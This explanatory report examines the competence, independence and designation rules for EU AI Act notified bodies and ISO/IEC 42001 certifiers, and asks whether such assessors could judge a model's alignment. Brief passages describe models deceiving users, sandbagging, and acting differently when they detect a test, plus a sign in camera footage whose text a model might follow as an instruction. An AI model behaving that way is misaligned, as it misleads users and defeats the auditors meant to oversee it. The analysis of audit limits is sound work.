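# Competence requirements for EU AI Act notified bodies and ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and whether either could judge a model's alignment

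## Who checks AI, who checks the checkers, and what they can certify

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets written requirements. A laboratory that tests toys for lead does this, and so does an auditor who checks whether a factory follows its own quality procedures. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires outside assessment of certain high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in sensitive uses that the law lists or in products that EU safety law already covers. The law calls the outside assessors notified bodies, and its Article 31 sets conditions they must meet. Separately, a company can hire a private firm to certify that it manages its AI work according to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the conditions for those firms.

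Many people who worry about advanced AI want an outsider to tell them whether a model is aligned. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. Whether a notified body or a certification firm could ever vouch for that depends on how these assessors qualify and what they attest to when they issue a certificate.

### What counts as an assessment

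The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the field's common vocabulary. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the thing under assessment can be a product, a process, a person, an organization or a claim, and the outcome can be negative. A requirement is any "need or expectation that is stated". Auditors need to know the requirements before an audit to decide what information to collect, so they can't audit against an expectation that nobody has put into words. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines conformity assessment more narrowly, limiting it to the requirements that the Act sets for high-risk AI systems.

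Assessments also differ by who does them. A company that checks its own product carries out a first-party assessment, and a customer who checks a supplier carries out a second-party one. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Certification is a third party's written confirmation that a product or organization meets the requirements, while a company's own statement that it does is only a declaration. ISO/IEC point out that neither is a legal guarantee by itself.

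Under these definitions, a firm can be paid by the company it assesses and still be a third party. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) instead classes an auditor under contract to the developer as a second party, and reserves "third party" for people with no such contract, such as journalists, academic researchers and regulators. The paper's concern is "audit washing", where a hired auditor caters to the client. Certificates should be read with the ISO/IEC meaning in mind, but the label "third party" is weak evidence that payment hasn't influenced the assessor's judgment.

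### The chain of oversight

The provider is at the bottom of the chain. It is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The next level up is the assessor, which is a notified body under the AI Act or a certification body under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so in *Conformity assessment* it tells companies to look for an external certification body.

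Assessors must also be checked. A national notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. An accreditation body formally confirms that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks. Accreditation covers only those tasks, so being accredited to audit environmental management does not show that a firm understands AI.

The two lines of oversight can overlap. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body. It treats accreditation as the preferred way for an assessor to demonstrate technical competence under EU product law, but accepts that national authorities might have the means to do the evaluation themselves. So a notified body may be accredited, or it may have been evaluated only by a government department.

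Accreditation bodies check one another, through a procedure described in European co-operation for Accreditation's *Peer evaluation*. A team drawn from the staff of other national bodies reads the candidate's documents, visits its office, and accompanies its assessors to watch them work. The team reports, and a council decides whether the body may join or remain in the European agreement under which countries accept one another's accreditations. The European Commission and the member states oversee the arrangement. The 16 evaluations in 2024 took 1,241 person-days, or about 78 each. The national bodies' accreditations under the agreement totalled 35,080 that year, nearly half of them for testing. Only 1,275 were for certifying management systems, the category that includes ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

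A worldwide tier sits above the European one. A single organization has replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories, and began full operations on 1 January 2026 with its own recognition arrangement, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). The aim is for a certificate from one country to be accepted in another.

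Most of this supervision doesn't involve examining an AI directly. A peer evaluator watches an accreditation assessor, who examines a certification body, whose auditors examine the company. Nobody higher up routinely repeats the auditors' work on the AI. If an auditor misreads a test result, the people above will notice only if the mistake shows up in the paperwork or happens during an audit they are observing. This system is therefore better at catching sloppy procedure than technical errors that auditors and their observers share.

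### Organization, system, model

An assessor can use "the AI" to mean quite different things. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* that some requirements in the draft AI Act concerned the conduct of organizations and others the technical properties of particular systems, and that audits of each complemented one another. This section distinguishes three objects of assessment.

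ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organization's **management system**, meaning the policies, roles, processes and controls through which it runs its AI work. The auditor examines the organization and considers the AI as one of the things it manages.

**An AI system put to a defined use** has limits set by its provider. The EU AI Act calls these limits the system's intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. The system may be a product by itself or part of a larger one, such as a safety component whose failure would endanger someone.

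**A model** is harder to define. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched laws, standards and academic papers and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system adds an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the components. Under this definition, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot and a database the chatbot looks things up in are part of the system rather than the model.

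The AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into different systems. The same model might be used in both a homework tutor and a program that writes software, so it has no single intended purpose for an assessor to judge it against.

Findings about one object, such as a model, do not carry over to another, such as the company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the mistake of judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error". One of its examples is a model with a propensity to deceive users, which a company might still keep at low risk with strong controls. Conversely, a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm once software lets it string together many actions over a long task. The paper concludes that auditors should look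 at the company as a whole. That seems right for assessing risk, which depends on everything the company does with its models, but it is less helpful for assessing the model itself. A well-run company can own a model with a harmful tendency, and the company's controls no longer apply when another firm builds on that model.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company sells a customer-service chatbot built on a language model and wants an outsider to reassure buyers about deception. The outsider could sign any of at least four statements.

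The claim **"The company tests for deception"** is about process. To check it, the auditor reads the testing procedure, asks who is responsible for it, picks a few past releases and checks that somebody ran the tests. This mostly takes ordinary auditing skill, plus enough knowledge of AI to recognize a deception test. The auditor usually needs access only to documents and staff. The claim can be true even if the tests are poor, or if the company ran excellent tests, got alarming results and released the chatbot anyway.

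**"The test report is complete."** This documentation claim is harder to assess. A report may have every heading that a template requires and still leave out a run that went badly. Reading the report more closely won't reveal the omission, so the assessor has to compare it with the underlying logs. They also need to know what a competent deception test involves to notice other gaps, such as a missing model version. Hartmann and colleagues observe that outside researchers sometimes get only documentation. With that access, an assessor can confirm that the required headings are there, but not that the report includes every run.

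To support a claim such as "The chatbot gave deceptive answers to 2% of these 1,000 prompts," an assessor has to run the system and first decide which answers count as deceptive. A chatbot that gives the wrong refund deadline may simply be mistaken. Calling the answer deceptive means, roughly, that the system had better information and steered the user away from it. The assessor needs a rule for telling mistakes from deception, and evidence that the people or programs grading the answers apply it consistently. This takes expertise in AI evaluation, which auditing experience does not supply.

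Two percent of 1,000 is 20 answers. If the prompts are a random sample from a larger pool of questions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the rate in that pool is about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the company picked the prompts by hand, there is no such interval, and the result describes only those 1,000 prompts.

A researcher with an ordinary customer account could produce a figure like this without seeing any internal documents, so producing it doesn't necessarily require more access than checking the documentation. But an assessor who signs off on the figure as a fact about the product must also establish that the tested version is the one customers get, with the same instructions and filters. To check this, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare statistical signatures of the two models, which requires the company's cooperation.

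**"The model does not tend to deceive."** This is a behavioral judgment, meaning a conclusion about what a model tends to do across situations, including untested ones. It is about the model rather than the chatbot, so the company's filters and instructions no longer count in its favor. It also covers future behavior as well as past results. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which can confirm results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Checking the 2% figure is verification. Judging the model's tendencies resembles validation, except that validation concerns a specific use and this claim covers all uses.

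More testing helps only to a limited extent. If the model had given no deceptive answers to 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the true rate could still, at the 95% confidence level, be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 deceptive answers a day in a service that gives a million. A larger sample would lower that figure, but only for situations like those in the sample. If the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently, more tests add expense without correcting the error. Brundage and colleagues discuss a version of this problem called "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability, and they want auditors to use access to the model's internals when investigating it. An assessor would need this white-box access, which covers the model's parameters and inner workings as well as its answers, and the research skill to infer from the model's training and internals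 how it will act in other situations.

The same authors give some idea of what deeper access costs. They grade audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the system through its programming interface, plus limited internal information |
| 2 | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews |
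| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any area of concern |
| 4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. These levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, so they do not correspond one-to-one with the four kinds of claim. Level 4 would rule out deception by the company, but an auditor could be certain that the company is honest and still not know what its model will do.

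Calling a model aligned is a very broad judgment about its behavior. Deceiving users is only one of the ways a model can depart from what people intend, and the condition "including when nobody is watching it" is hard to reproduce in a test, because testing a model is a way of watching it. Intentions can also conflict, as when the company behind the chatbot wants it to recommend the expensive plan and the user wants the cheap one. Before anyone can assess the model against "what its developers and users intend", somebody has to write down whose intention prevails and how often the model may fall short.

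### Five questions

Certificates tend to look alike, whether they concern a medical implant, a face-recognition system or a company's AI policies. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Who may assess? The answer includes who appoints the assessors and who can remove them.
2. What must they know? A rule may ask for general auditing experience, for knowledge of AI, or for skill in testing the particular technology.
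3. How independent must they be, both of the company under assessment and of its money?
4. What may they look at? Documents, staff, a working system, training data and model parameters each support different conclusions, and a right to ask for something is worth less if the company can refuse.
5. What kind of claim can they make at the end: process, documentation, measured property or behavioral judgment?

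## What the AI Act demands of a notified body's staff and independence

The AI Act's conditions for becoming a notified body take up twelve paragraphs, or about a page, in *Article 31*, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk site. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change any of them. The Act's preamble gives a shorter list of what the lawmakers cared about: "independence, competence, absence of conflicts of interests and suitable cybersecurity requirements" (*Recital 126*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

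Article 31 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 31*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the AI systems themselves to December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws. Firms can therefore qualify as assessors well before most providers need one.

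Under paragraphs 1 to 3 of Article 31, a notified body must be established under the national law of an EU country and have legal personality, which means it can sign contracts and be sued. It needs the resources, quality management and procedures that its tasks require, and its structure and reporting lines must "ensure confidence" in its results. An authority can check the legal form in a company register, but has to judge how much confidence is enough. Much of Article 31 requires similar judgment.

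### Independence

Suppose a company sells football stadiums a system that looks for banned spectators in camera footage. Paragraph 4 requires the notified body to be independent of that company, the provider, and of any other "operator" with an economic interest in the system. The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors, authorised representatives and deployers (organizations that use a system), as shown in another law firm's marked-up copy, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). So a stadium owner who has bought the system can't also control the firm that assesses it.

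A notified body must also be independent of the provider's competitors. A competitor would have a motive to fail the system and could learn how it works by assessing it.

Paragraph 5 goes further, because it covers high-risk AI systems in general and not only the one under assessment. The body, its top management and the staff who carry out its assessments may not be "directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use" of such systems, or represent anyone who is. An engineer who works part-time on high-risk software for ranking job applicants therefore can't assess stadium cameras, even though the two products are unrelated.

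Taken alone, the ban on "use" might stop a notified body from buying a high-risk hiring tool for its own personnel department. Paragraph 4, however, allows the use of assessed systems that the body needs for its operations, and allows personal use. The two paragraphs are consistent if the ban is meant for firms that run high-risk systems as a business, but that is an interpretation.

The Act sets no waiting period for people who recently left an AI developer. An authority that doubted such a person's neutrality would have to rely on broader wording, such as the duty in paragraph 6 to safeguard impartiality. A long waiting period would make it harder to recruit qualified staff, since AI developers employ many of the people who know how to test these systems.

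Paragraph 5 also bans any activity that might conflict with independent judgment in the work for which the body is notified, particularly consultancy. A consultant who helped the stadium company write its risk assessment would later be assessing their own work. But the Act doesn't define consultancy. A firm can probably run public training courses on the AI Act, but it can't coach a provider through its application. A paid "readiness check" before the real assessment is a less clear case, and the authority has to decide.

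Under paragraph 6, the body must write down its procedures for staying impartial and apply them throughout the organization. The authority can then inspect, for example, staff declarations of financial interests or a rule that the person who signs the certificate must not have carried out the assessment.

### The provider pays

Notified bodies are often private firms that work under contract to the providers they assess. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's national accreditation body, notes that scholars have criticized the Act for this. Hartmann and colleagues call the concern "audit washing". Under the Act's procedure, the provider picks its notified body, so a strict body may lose customers to a lenient one.

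Article 31 doesn't regulate fees, for example by setting a tariff or sending the money through a public fund. It also doesn't expressly forbid a body from paying its assessors a bonus for each certificate, although an authority could object to such a bonus under paragraph 6. The lawmakers relied on the independence rules and on the threat of a body losing its designation. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, an authority with good reason to think that a body no longer meets Article 31 must investigate, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act. The authority must also make the body suspend or withdraw any certificates that it should not have issued.

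That is a serious penalty, but it only works if somebody notices the bad assessments. Notified bodies must hand over their documentation on request, including providers' documents. An authority that reads those files is more likely to notice a missing step or a conflict of interest than to notice that a test was too easy.

Article 34 puts some pressure on notified bodies to be less demanding. It requires them to avoid unnecessary burdens for providers and keep costs down for small companies, while still respecting the rigor that the Act requires. Article 31(8) similarly requires procedures that take account of the provider's size, sector and structure and the system's complexity. This is reasonable, since a three-person company can't produce the paperwork of a large one. But a client who finds the assessment too demanding can also cite these provisions to support a complaint.

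Under the 2026 amendments, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is responsible for assessing a small group of high-risk systems before they go on sale. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can take it away with immediate effect. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

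This answers much of the objection, because a body has a reason to please its client mainly when it hopes to be hired again, and here the Commission assigns the work. But the arrangement covers few systems. The system must be high-risk and need a third-party assessment. It must also either be built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or group, with several exceptions, or be part of a very large online platform or search engine. A company that builds its stadium software on somebody else's model would normally still choose and pay its own assessor.

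### Secrecy, security and insurance

Assessors see material that providers want to keep secret, such as training data and technical documentation. Paragraph 7 requires procedures that bind the body's staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors to confidentiality, except where the law requires disclosure. Staff owe professional secrecy about everything they learn in the work, except toward the notifying authorities of the country where they carry it out.

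So the authority can examine an assessor's work, but hardly anyone else can. Providers have to enter a scanned copy of the certificate in an EU database of high-risk systems, so outsiders can often learn the result, but not which tests the assessor ran or how close the system came to failing, unless the provider publishes that. Article 31 gives outside researchers no right to see the tests, though they might be the people best able to spot a weak one.

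The requirement for "suitable" cybersecurity in paragraph 2 matters for the same reason. A body that assesses five rival companies holds confidential material from all five, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. The article doesn't specify a security standard or minimum measures.

Paragraph 9 requires "appropriate" liability insurance, again with no minimum sum. A body doesn't need it if the member state assumes liability under national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. The lawmakers evidently allowed for state assessors as well as private firms. A state assessor wouldn't depend on winning clients, though it would have to hire from the same small pool of experts.

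Paragraph 12 requires notified bodies to take part in a coordination group, directly or through a representative. They must also take part or be represented in the European standards organizations, or at least keep up with the relevant standards. The coordination group could be useful if bodies use it to compare how they test similar systems, but Article 38, which creates the group, gives it no power to set a minimum level of skill.

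### What the staff must know

Paragraph 10 requires "the requisite competence in the specific field", whether the body does the work itself or someone else does it on the body's behalf. Paragraph 11 is more concrete. The body must have "permanent availability" of enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific personnel with experience and knowledge in these areas:

- the relevant types of AI systems
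- data and "data computing", a term that the Act does not define
- the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as training data, technical documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity

The staff need experience as well as knowledge, so a newly qualified graduate wouldn't be enough. It makes more sense to read the sentence as a requirement for the team as a whole, because a strict reading would require even the administrative staff to have experience with data computing.

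Availability is a weaker condition than employment. Jacobs and colleagues describe it as having access to qualified personnel, so a professor on a standing contract might count. But paragraph 11 also requires "sufficient internal competences" to evaluate outsiders' work for the body. A body that employed only sales staff and contracted out its assessments would fail this requirement, because nobody on staff could tell whether a freelancer had done the job properly.

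The paragraph doesn't mention skill in testing, which an assessor needs to measure, for example, the share of banned spectators that the stadium system misses. An authority has to decide for itself whether the "requisite competence" includes that skill. The authority probably should count it, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements.

The 2026 amendments let notified bodies under certain other product laws assess AI in those products if an earlier assessment of the bodies covered Article 31's paragraphs on independence and competence (4, 5, 10 and 11). This suggests that lawmakers consider those paragraphs the essential ones. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028.

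### Subsidiaries and subcontractors

A notified body that would rather not employ a specialist in every kind of AI can pass specific tasks to a subcontractor or subsidiary under Article 33, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke. It must ensure that the other firm meets the requirements of Article 31, and it must tell the notifying authority about the arrangement. It remains fully responsible for the work. It must also publish a list of its subsidiaries and, for five years after a subcontract ends, keep documents on the other firm's qualifications and work available to the authority.

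A notified body can subcontract work only if the provider agrees. This is an old feature of EU product law, and the directive on lifts has almost the same rule in *Article 26 Subsidiaries of and subcontracting by notified bodies*, with "the client" in place of the provider. The rule is fair to the provider, because another firm will see its secrets, but it also gives the provider a veto over who tests its product. Article 33 doesn't require a reason for refusing, so a provider could turn down a laboratory because of its reputation for finding faults. The notified body would then have to find another laboratory, do the test itself or refuse the certificate.

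Requiring subcontractors to meet Article 31 could rule out much of the market. A company that tests language models for developers and also advises them on how to fix the problems may breach the consultancy ban. A university laboratory that develops its own high-risk medical AI would struggle to meet paragraph 5. Taken literally, paragraph 1 would exclude testing companies based in the United States and freelancers who work under their own names, since a notified body must have legal personality under the law of a member state. An authority might apply these requirements less strictly to a small task, but Article 33 has no exception for one.

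A notified body also has to understand the tasks it hands over to others. If a laboratory reports that 12 of the 5,000 hostile prompts it tried on a system worked, someone at the notified body has to know whether those were sensible prompts to try, or the body will be endorsing a conclusion it can't check. That person should ask who wrote the prompts, whether the laboratory adapted them after the first failures, and what counted as working.

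### No degrees, no years, no test

Article 31 does not require assessors to hold a particular degree, have a set number of years' experience in the field or pass an examination. It also does not require anyone to check whether assessors can spot a fault in a real system. EU law on medical devices specifies the qualifications of notified bodies' staff in far more detail.

There is a good argument for leaving this open. When the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, ChatGPT had been available for about a year and a half, so a rule requiring ten years' experience with such chatbots would have excluded everyone. Requiring a computer science degree would exclude capable testers who came from statistics or psychology. The lawmakers knew experts were scarce. Recital 145, which appears beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*, mentions a "lack of knowledge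 and expertise in the market" and provides for EU innovation hubs and testing facilities to give notified bodies technical and scientific support. Overly strict entry conditions might leave too few notified bodies, and providers would have to wait for one.

The opposing argument is that nobody can tell what the minimum is. Each of the 27 member states has at least one notifying authority, and "sufficient" personnel could mean two experienced engineers in one country and ten in another. A firm with offices in several countries would have a reason to set up its notified body where the authority requires less. Anyone who later doubted the body's competence would find it hard to show that the firm had broken a rule with no threshold.

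Technical standards could fill in some of this. Europe's national accreditation bodies have agreed to prefer EN ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies that follow the AI Act's own assessment procedure. Jacobs and colleagues explain that this preference isn't binding and that the standard is a general one for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Accreditors sometimes add requirements, and for certain procedures under the laws on machinery, boats and radio equipment, auditors must have enough product knowledge to make "professional judgments related to product requirements". That requirement is still far from a test of whether someone can assess a language model.

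The need for flexibility is a convincing reason not to specify degrees or years of experience in the law. It is a much weaker reason to leave out tests of skill, because an authority can change a practical test every year as the technology changes. The lawmakers could have required applicants to show that they can find faults in a working system, and left the method to the authorities. Instead, each authority may decide whether to ask for such a demonstration.

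### From face recognition to a language model

Suppose a notified body already assesses the stadium company's system. The company now plans to build a new version on another firm's general-purpose language model, which can also process images. A guard would type "Did anyone on the banned list come in by the north gate?" and get a written answer, instead of watching for alerts.

The body's existing designation doesn't cover this. The Digital Omnibus gave the Act a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess, with one set for uses and products and another for technologies. The body holds AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. But AIH 0204 belongs to a group that excludes generative AI and general-purpose systems, so the body needs AIH 0301, for "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose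 AI models". Article 36 requires it to go through the application procedure again to extend its scope.

The authority would probably start with paragraph 11 and ask who on the staff has experience with generative systems. The current team knows how to test face matching by running thousands of pairs of photographs with known answers and counting how often the system matches two different people or fails to match two photographs of the same person. The new version might answer a guard's question with "A man resembling entry 41 came in at about seven," and someone has to decide whether that counts as a match. The answer may change if the guard phrases the question differently, and the model may describe a person who was never there. A sign held up to the camera could also affect the answer, because a model that reads text in images can treat the text as an instruction. Experience with face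 matching helps with some of this, but a team that has only tested face matching has never had to grade free text.

So the authority can ask for the employment records of the people who would do this work, reports of earlier tests they ran on language models, and the applicant's written method for grading answers. If the applicant says a laboratory will do the testing, the authority can ask which employee would check the laboratory's report and what qualifies that person to do it. It can also ask whether the laboratory meets Article 31. It can't yet be sure that the laboratory will do the work, since each provider has to agree to that.

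The authority should also re-examine the body's independence, because another company now has a stake in the system. The Act's definition of a provider includes firms that develop general-purpose models, and every provider counts as an operator. If the model's developer earns money each time a guard asks a question, it has an economic interest in the stadium system, so paragraph 4 requires the notified body to be independent of the developer too. The authority should ask whether the body or its managers have done paid work for that developer, which it had no reason to ask when the body assessed only face matching.

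The remaining paragraphs raise the questions of whether the body's liability insurance covers generative systems, whether it has a procedure for a system this complex, and whether anyone there follows the relevant standards work. The body must also decide where to keep the hostile prompts that worked, since they would help anyone who wants to fool the cameras.

Suppose the applicant has good answers to all of this except the first. It has two engineers who took a short course on language models and helped on one earlier project. The authority must decide whether they are "sufficient" personnel with "experience and knowledge". It could test them by planting a few faults in a language-model system and seeing how many they find. Neither Article 28 nor Article 29 settles whether the authority may require such a test. The applicant might object that Article 29 requires "documentary evidence" from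 applicants without an accreditation certificate and doesn't mention practical exercises. The authority could reply that Article 28 makes it responsible for setting up the necessary assessment procedures.

If the authority says yes, the body gets a broad permission, because the list has only one code for generative AI, AIH 0301. It divides older kinds of machine learning into five codes, mostly by the kind of data they process. The body would still need the right code for the use, but within biometric identification, AIH 0301 would let the two engineers assess systems that generate speech or images as well as text, even if they had been asked only about a chatbot for stadium guards.

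## How notified bodies are designated, and how many there are

Suppose a Dutch testing firm wants to assess face-recognition systems like the one in the stadium. It first has to show a national authority that it meets the requirements of Article 31. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. The firm can't issue certificates under the AI Act until that process ends, however skilled its staff are.

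### The application

A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority of its own country. Under Article 29 of the Act (Osborne Clarke's copy), it describes the assessment work it wants to do, the procedures it would follow and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It also attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one.

In the Netherlands, that certificate comes from the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), the national accreditation body. RvA's *ASR006 Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025) describes how RvA accredits firms that want to become notified bodies. The certificate is strong evidence for a firm's application, but the firm can't start work as a notified body unless the national authority decides to designate and notify it.

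A firm without a certificate must instead submit documents that let the authority verify and monitor its compliance, according to the text on SpringLex, a site that reproduces EU laws. This moves much of the technical judgment from the accreditation body to the authority, whose staff have to read the firm's test methods and decide whether they would reveal a bad face-matching system.

Article 28 requires the notifying authority to have an "adequate" number of competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law. "Adequate" is as vague as "sufficient", the term used for notified bodies' personnel. Whoever decides on a notification can't be the person who assessed the applicant, and the authority can't sell consultancy or compete with the firms it supervises. A member state may give the assessment and monitoring to its accreditation body, which is sensible for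 a country with few AI specialists in government.

The accreditation step alone can take months. RvA's *Optimization of our services* reports that existing clients who wanted to extend their accreditation to new activities waited six months on average in 2025, up from five in 2024. RvA attributes the delay to staff departures. The averages cover all fields, so an AI application could take more or less time.

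### Two weeks to object

An authority that accepts a firm's application enters the firm in the Commission's electronic notification tool, along with the types of AI system the firm may assess and proof of its competence. Under Article 30, the Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the firm is accredited, or two months if the authority relied on documentary evidence. The firm can start work if nobody objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults the countries involved and the firm, then decides whether the authorization is justified.

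Two weeks gives the Portuguese authority, for example, very little time to judge whether a Dutch firm can test face recognition, though it is enough to notice a missing document or a known conflict of interest. When a firm is accredited, the other countries therefore mostly have to trust the accreditor, and the longer period for firms without accreditation suggests that lawmakers expected this. A mistake also affects countries other than the Netherlands, because providers in any member state can use the firm's certificates to sell across the EU.

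The firm then gets a single identification number, even if authorities have notified it under several EU laws. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the notified bodies and their permitted activities (European Commission, *Article 35*). It keeps its lists of notified bodies in a database called NANDO (European Commission, *Notified Bodies*).

### Keeping the designation, and losing it

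A notified body must update its documents whenever something relevant changes. If its only two engineers who understand face matching resign, for example, it should tell the authority. The Act requires regular monitoring but doesn't set an interval, so an authority that visits every year and one that visits every four could both claim to comply.

Before an authority restricts, suspends or withdraws a notified body's designation, it must let the body give its views. If the authority goes ahead, the body has ten days to tell the providers concerned. The authority has three months to report to the Commission and the other member states on how the change affects the body's existing certificates.

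Article 36 also protects providers whose certificates were sound. When a body loses its designation, a certificate it issued can stay valid for nine months if the authorities in the provider's country confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes responsibility for the system in writing. Authorities can extend this period. The rule only helps if another body has the right scope and spare capacity. While there are few bodies, withdrawing a designation could also take safe products off the market, which gives authorities a reason to hesitate.

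Article 37 lets the Commission step in when a member state doesn't. The Commission can investigate a notified body if there are reasons to doubt its competence, and the national authority must hand over all relevant information on request.

The Commission could, for example, ask why a body certified a system that later misidentified hundreds of people. But it would have to judge the body against Article 31, which doesn't define a minimum level of skill. Article 37 doesn't mention retesting a certified system, which would often be the best way to find out whether the original assessment was good. The Commission will probably depend on complaints, incidents, or the market surveillance authorities that check products already on sale.

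Article 38 could make countries' designation decisions more consistent. It requires the Commission to arrange a coordination group for notified bodies and exchanges of knowledge and good practice between notifying authorities. If authorities use these exchanges to compare how they tested applicants' skills, they could develop a shared minimum standard without a change in the law.

### The standard that could define competence

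Article 32 provides a more formal way to set a minimum. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Article 32 applies this rule to assessors, so a firm that shows it meets the relevant standard is presumed to meet the requirements of Article 31 that the standard covers.

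Suppose a standard required anyone who grades a chatbot's answers to first reach a set level of agreement with expert graders on a sample. An applicant that met it could expect any of the 27 countries to accept its graders, unless the authority there had a specific reason to doubt them. Applicants could still prove their competence in other ways, but authorities would have a common level to compare them with.

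In May 2023, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organizations, a standardisation request covering ten subjects. The last was conformity assessment, for which the Commission asked for criteria for assessing the competence of the people who carry out assessments, both outside assessors and providers' employees who assess their own company's systems. Such criteria could make Article 31's requirements for staff more specific. They would help less with its rules on ownership, insurance or consultancy, which concern the firm.

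The standards organizations produced a technical report in 2024, listed in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*. It covers what an assessor can examine, which procedures EU law offers, and which existing standards apply to activities such as testing, inspection and certification. The report is useful background for an applicant, but a technical report is informative and doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Article 32 has no practical effect until the Official Journal lists a standard that covers assessors.

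Standards were still late in mid-2026. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites their "delayed preparation" as one reason for changing the Act. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. Those standards concern the requirements for AI systems and the duties of the companies that make and use them. The rules for notified bodies are in a different section of the Act, so the new request need not address assessors' competence.

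Commission guidelines could fill the gap sooner. A list of planned guidance on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments share documents, includes guidelines on "the competences and designation procedure for conformity assessment bodies". It is unclear whether the Commission has published them since. The Omnibus sets no deadline for them, though it does set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product laws. Guidelines on competences wouldn't create a presumption of conformity, but an authority could use them to justify asking an applicant for a practical test.

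Late standards can also increase demand for notified bodies. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements. A manufacturer that has not done so needs a notified body.

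### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postpones the rules for the listed sensitive uses, including biometrics, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers blamed delays in standards and guidance, and in setting up national authorities and "conformity assessment frameworks at national level". They didn't specifically mention a lack of notified bodies, but a country without a working notifying authority can't designate any. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if there are still too few assessors.

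The Omnibus's best-known change for notified bodies is the single application. A firm that wants to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment. Bodies already designated under a product law can also use this route to add the AI Act. The product law must itself provide for such a procedure, because the Omnibus doesn't create one for sectors that lack it. The preamble gives the two EU regulations on medical devices as examples of relevant product laws, but only "where such an application and procedure is established".

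A body with designations under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and the result counts for all of them. The authority that handles the product law also handles the joint application, unless the member state picks another. In any designation procedure under the Act, a body can reuse documents from earlier designations. This should save a lot of repeated work on matters such as legal status and insurance, but less on AI competence, because proof that a firm can test pacemakers is weak evidence that it can test the software that reads a scan.

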